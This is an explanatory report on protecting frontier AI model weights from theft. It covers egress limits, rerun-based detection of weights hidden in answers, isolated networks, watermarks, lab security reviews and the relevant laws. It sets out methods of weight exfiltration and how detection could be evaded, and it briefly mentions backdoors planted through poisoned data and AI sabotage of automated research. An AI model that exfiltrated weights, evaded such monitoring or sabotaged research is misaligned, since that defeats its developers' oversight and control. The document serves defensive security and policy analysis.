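Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and its servers send out one terabyte a day. A thief who could use only 0.5 per cent of that traffic unnoticed would need 200 days to steal the model, or 20 days if they first compressed the file tenfold.

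Attackers could realistically compress the weights before copying them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that this could shorten a theft from months to days. They tried retraining a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this helped by only 3 to 10 per cent. RAND advises defenders to plan as if the weights were at most a tenth of their file size.

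The limits apply only to some ways of using the weights at SL3, but to every connection at SL4. At SL4, hardware enforces them, such as low-capacity cables that a hacker cannot reconfigure. The table shows the formula's results for the example above and for limits that RAND suggests.

| Limit | Data that can leave | Time to take 1 TB | Time after tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with all traffic usable | 1 TB a day | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
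| 0.5 per cent of traffic usable | 5 GB a day | 200 days | 20 days |
| SL3: one researcher's quota | 1 GB a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| SL3: quotas of 50 researchers | 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4: 5 per cent of the file size a year | 50 GB a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: everything leaving the isolated network | 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |

The SL3 quotas would stop a lone researcher, but not an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts. The combined quotas would also far exceed RAND's other suggested limit for the same system, which keeps total output per year below 1 per cent of the file size. The SL5 limit looks loose too, but at that level several people have to review and approve each transfer.

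Public services are much harder to limit. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. The SL4 limit in the table allows each protected site to send out 137 megabytes a day, enough for only about 4,600 such users. A service with 100 million users would send out three terabytes a day.

This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about rate limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The supporters have the better case when the limits apply to internal research systems, and the critics do when they apply to popular products.

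Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary in 2025. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking weights. The company expects to tighten the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very hard to finish taking the weights before being detected. To introduce the limits, Anthropic also had to work out how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

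### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

A company that cannot reduce its traffic can try to reduce the share of it that a thief can use. A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by rerunning some requests on a trusted server.

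A language model picks each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines those choices. With the same weights, prompt and seed, an honest rerun should give almost the same answer. The company logs all three for every request, along with the answer, and the trusted server reruns a random sample. Small rounding differences can change a token even in an honest run, so the server estimates how likely each token was and flags the improbable ones.

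To avoid detection, a thief can then hide data only in tokens where honest runs might differ, which made up about 2 per cent of the total in the experiments. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process all the finished text at once.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on two of Meta's Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which have between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. On the largest model, the method left less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the traffic usable for theft. The 200 days in the table is based on this result.

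The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent for this result, but its introduction gives 0.01 per cent. If the rate is per token, 500-token answers would average up to five false alarms each at the first rate and one in every 20 answers at the second. A security team could tolerate the second rate much more easily.

The 0.5 per cent is an upper bound, so a real thief would probably get less. But the bound holds only if the logs are complete and nobody can alter them, the thief cannot influence the seeds or predict which requests the checking server will check, and the weights cannot leave by another route. The checking server must also be secure, even though the attacker has already broken into the main ones. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it separate hardware and software, and perhaps almost no network connection. All four test models were much smaller than frontier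 models, and some common techniques for speeding up models would require changes to the check.

### Complete isolation

At SL5, RAND recommends keeping the weights used for training and most research on a network with no outside connection. Armed guards would protect the site, nobody would work with the system alone, and inspectors would regularly check the equipment for hidden devices. For a model that serves customers, RAND proposes a sealed device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights, similar to the hardware security modules that companies use to protect cryptographic keys. RAND knew of no such device for AI in 2024.

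*SL5 Standard for AI Security* develops the idea of an isolated network in more detail. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, published this first draft in March 2026. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier laboratories. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

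It is written mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research. Such a laboratory would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the laboratory would lose less from isolation.

Within the isolated network, the draft places the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility. Only code that the laboratory has tested and signed can run there, and a physical bandwidth limit restricts how much data can leave. Larger transfers require encrypted storage devices. Most research happens outside the enclaves but still inside the isolated network, which can include offices in other cities. Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the data.

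The draft divides staff into five tiers by what they can access. The lowest tier needs only basic checks, while the top two require interviews with the employee and referees. Monitoring and contractual obligations become stricter as access increases. Only people in the highest tier may enter protected areas unescorted, and even they must work in pairs.

The task force does not know whether private companies can vet people well enough to resist the most capable states, or whether governments will have to help. It is also unsure whether any long-distance link can be made safe against such attackers. If none can, training a model across several sites may be impractical, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data on physical devices. Laboratories also have no reliable way to detect malicious material in the training data they bring in, and such material could plant a backdoor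 in an isolated model.

Better engineering might secure the links, but it cannot give companies the state's vetting powers, which Aschenbrenner thought they would need.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner adds to the weights. Brown and colleagues encoded a short message recording when and where a copy was made in small changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. An owner who knows which weights to examine can recover the message from a stolen file. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor, so a company could mark the copy on each server differently and learn which copy leaked.

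The watermark survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 per cent of its bits changed, and error correction recovered the whole message. But Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. They also used far fewer tokens in this test than the 50 million to one billion they used to restore compressed models, so it shows little about whether the watermark would survive if a thief altered the weights heavily.

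A fingerprint requires no change to the model. The owner records distinctive patterns in the existing weights, or the model's answers to unusual questions, and looks for the same features in a suspected copy. This can work even for a model that leaked without a watermark. Fingerprints based on answers can also be checked when the suspected copy is available only through an API, whereas reading a watermark in the weights requires the file. But a distilled model may imitate the original's answers, so matching answers are weaker evidence of stolen weights than matching patterns in the weights are.

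Both methods depend on the owner finding the suspected copy. They may deter an employee or customer who expects the file to become public, as Mistral's watermarked model did. If a state runs a stolen model in secret, the owner has nothing to examine, and even a perfect match comes after the thief has a working copy.

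## How well laboratories are protected and what the law asks of them

Laboratories publish few details of their security, and outsiders can rarely test it, so assessments rely mainly on staff interviews, reviews done with partial access, and the companies' own accounts.

### What outside reviewers found

In 2022 the US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, to study the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and published its report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024. It found that many of the laboratories' technical staff privately doubted that their employers could withstand a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Gladstone thought that such a campaign would probably succeed unless the government helped the laboratories directly, and that one might already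 have succeeded.

Interviews can reveal shortcuts that don't appear in written policies. But worried employees may be more willing to talk than their colleagues, and Gladstone did not grade individual laboratories or test their systems. Its findings also predate the protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025.

Gladstone's founders, the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, later spent a year studying data centres and visited one. They concluded that the top AI data centres are vulnerable to model theft and to cheap sabotage that could disable the sites for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. A single site visit is not enough to support the headline's claim about every data centre. Edouard Harris's warning about timing is harder to dismiss. He said that companies could end up with dozens of sites that nobody can refit to the necessary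 standard.

In the most recent assessment, reported by the Financial Times on 4 December 2026, security reviews placed the two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

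Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews and said that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to distrust a precise grade, because a reviewer without access cannot confirm how many people can copy the weights or whether the limits on outgoing data work. Such a reviewer would also miss hidden flaws, so the true level of security could be lower or higher than the grade.

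Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 supports part of the finding. As Faisal describes it, the company conceded that neither it nor any other frontier developer had good enough security for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It put sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Excluding such states is compatible with SL3, but excluding sophisticated insiders is not, because SL3 covers insiders. OpenAI has made no comparable admission, so its grade is based on Rosen and the newspaper's two sources.

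### Which attackers Anthropic's standard covers

Anthropic sets its own targets in a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2025, it has used protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for its most capable models. ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers, and Anthropic has changed its list of attackers several times.

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, aimed to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and very expensive for states. The more specific October 2024 version covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

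On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers. It defined them as insiders who have lasting access, or can request more access, to systems that process weights. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the company had weakened its standard just before having to meet it, and that the definition might cover many employees.

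Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its main worry at this level was that many people would get an unguarded model and use it to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that its concerns about automated research involved sabotage by the AI itself.

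The argument about jailbreaks leaves out the fact that a thief can publish the file. The person who leaked LLaMA gave everyone a model without safeguards through one download link. Anthropic can block a jailbreak once it finds it, but it cannot recall a published file. The exclusion makes more sense for an employee who sells the weights to a single buyer who keeps them secret.

Anthropic still plans for these insiders, although its standard excludes them. Its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, in the update log published by Anthropic (2026), include a structured insider-threat programme, tests that simulate insider attacks, and fake weights to catch intruders. But Anthropic can meet its standard even if those measures would not stop a determined engineer.

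| Attacker | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups and industrial spies | Covered | Covered |
| Employee with lasting access to systems that process weights | Covered | Excluded |
| State using broad, untargeted techniques | No separate category | Covered |
| State targeting the company with new methods | Left to SL4 and SL5 | Excluded |

The two scales also grade different things. RAND's level applies to the system that holds the weights, while Anthropic assigns protections to each model, including safeguards against misuse by customers. In February 2026, it kept Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

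Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic meets the standard as written. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic Is (Probably) Not Meeting Its RSP Security Commitments* (2025) that weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic runs its models in large technology companies' data centres, and its standard covers theft by corporate spies. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could stop a determined team inside one of these hosts. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. The details of those arrangements are confidential, so neither side could settle the matter in public.

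### From promises to recommendations

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

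Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, or can automate AI research. For weapons risks, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects but does not commit to a security level.

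A developer crosses the threshold for automated research when its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or when it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. So by its own recommendation it should now have security close to SL4, at least one level above where the reviews reportedly placed it. The policy would require it to delay development until its security caught up, but only in certain cases, such as when it had a clear lead over its competitors.

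Even SL4 might not achieve the recommendation's goal. Anthropic wants to keep theft from helping anyone cause a catastrophe, including groups backed by top-tier states. If such a state made stealing an automated researcher its top priority, as Aschenbrenner expects, SL4 would probably not be enough, because only SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. This makes its targets easier to compare with an outside assessment, but they are only recommendations. Google DeepMind also warns that one company's security achieves much less if others don't do the same.

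The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs security controls such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework does not match either level to one of RAND's security levels, so a grade of SL3 does not show whether OpenAI is following the framework.

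### Laws, orders and export rules

Most of the legal measures apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to capture the largest models.

| Measure | Duty that bears on weights | Main threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Tell the government who holds the weights and how the developer protects them | 10²⁶ operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
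| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Obtain a licence before exporting closed weights to most countries | 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Protect the model before training starts | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
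| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Undergo annual independent audits | Large frontier developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Has applied since August 2025 |

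Executive Order 14110 called for developers to report the "physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect" their model weights. It set no minimum standard for those measures, but the reports would have given officials confidential information about security at several laboratories at once. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 and had not completed it when Trump revoked the order.

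The Diffusion Rule treated closed weights as an export. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, and it let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries move weights more freely. Two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Export controls can stop a company from sending weights to a badly protected site abroad, but they do little to prevent theft, because thieves ignore licensing requirements.

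The two Californian bills differ most in what they require. SB 1047 would have required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" suited to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors", a phrase that covers state hackers. SB 53 instead requires a large developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The developer must then follow its published framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so its obligations depend on how much it has promised.

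SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency quietly copied a model and kept it, the developer would probably have no duty under this provision to tell the state, even though such a theft would be among the most important for officials to know about.

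New York can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European rule is the only one in the table that is both in force and sets a minimum for security itself, although "adequate" is vague. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, adds some detail. Signatories must name the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code does not specify how capable an insider they must stop.

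By October 2026, attention in Washington had turned to a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among a few congressional offices. After it leaked, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that it put Anthropic's existing proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argues that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Depending on its wording, such a law could remove SB 53's disclosure duty or Illinois's audits without adding a security requirement to replace them.

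### Disclosure or a required level

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the laboratories say about the risks and what they spend on cybersecurity. She told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Rosen says that better protection would mean isolating systems, tightening controls on suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow development. Requiring every laboratory to improve its security would ease the commons problem that Aschenbrenner described, and Anthropic's reasons for giving up unconditional commitments are a good argument for such a requirement.

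Opponents doubt that legislators can choose the right requirement. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Experts are still divided over SL4 and SL5, so a statute with a detailed list of measures could also lock in the wrong ones. Anthropic found its own lists of controls too rigid and now prefers developers to argue that their protections are sufficient. An American requirement would not bind a laboratory in China, although it would still make American weights harder to steal.

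These objections are stronger against a fixed list of security measures than against a required result. A law could specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop, depending on what its model can do, and leave the methods to engineers. SB 1047 came fairly close to this, but "reasonable" protection is a vague standard, and a company might learn only in court that it had not met it.

Disclosure is cheaper and quicker to introduce, and it lets outsiders compare companies' promises. It works less well for security than for many other subjects, because a useful description of a company's defences also helps attackers. SB 53 therefore lets developers remove details to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets and national security. Customers also may not punish a company for a weak framework, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

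### Who should check

Confidential audits could avoid the need to publish sensitive details, but someone has to choose and pay the auditor. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic Is Funding Its Own Independent Evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. No agreed standards for such evaluators existed yet.

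Anthropic has stricter rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their success should not depend entirely on continuing to work with AI developers. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their criticism, apart from confidential details. This helps them judge Anthropic's reasoning, but they cannot learn whether a security control works by reading about it. The Hacktron researchers, by contrast, found a way into OpenAI's code by attacking its systems.

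A government auditor would not depend on the laboratories for income and could use classified intelligence about how other states attack. But it would hold descriptions of every major laboratory's weaknesses in one place, and hackers have stolen sensitive files from the American government before. Private testers could instead work to a public standard, while officials check the testers and keep as few records as possible. This would reduce both the conflict of interest and the risk of theft.

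### Whether laboratories need the government's help

Gladstone considered direct government support necessary, and Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which companies cannot easily obtain themselves. At SL5, companies may also need the state's help with vetting. But officials who provide this help may expect a say in whom a laboratory hires and what it publishes.

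Laboratories need more outside help at higher security levels. Much of SL4 is engineering that a company can buy or build, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, though information about state attackers would help it choose what to build first. At SL5, vetting and counter-intelligence matter more. The need for outside help does not excuse a laboratory that falls short of SL3, because most of what it lacks is ordinary security practice and stricter control over its own staff.
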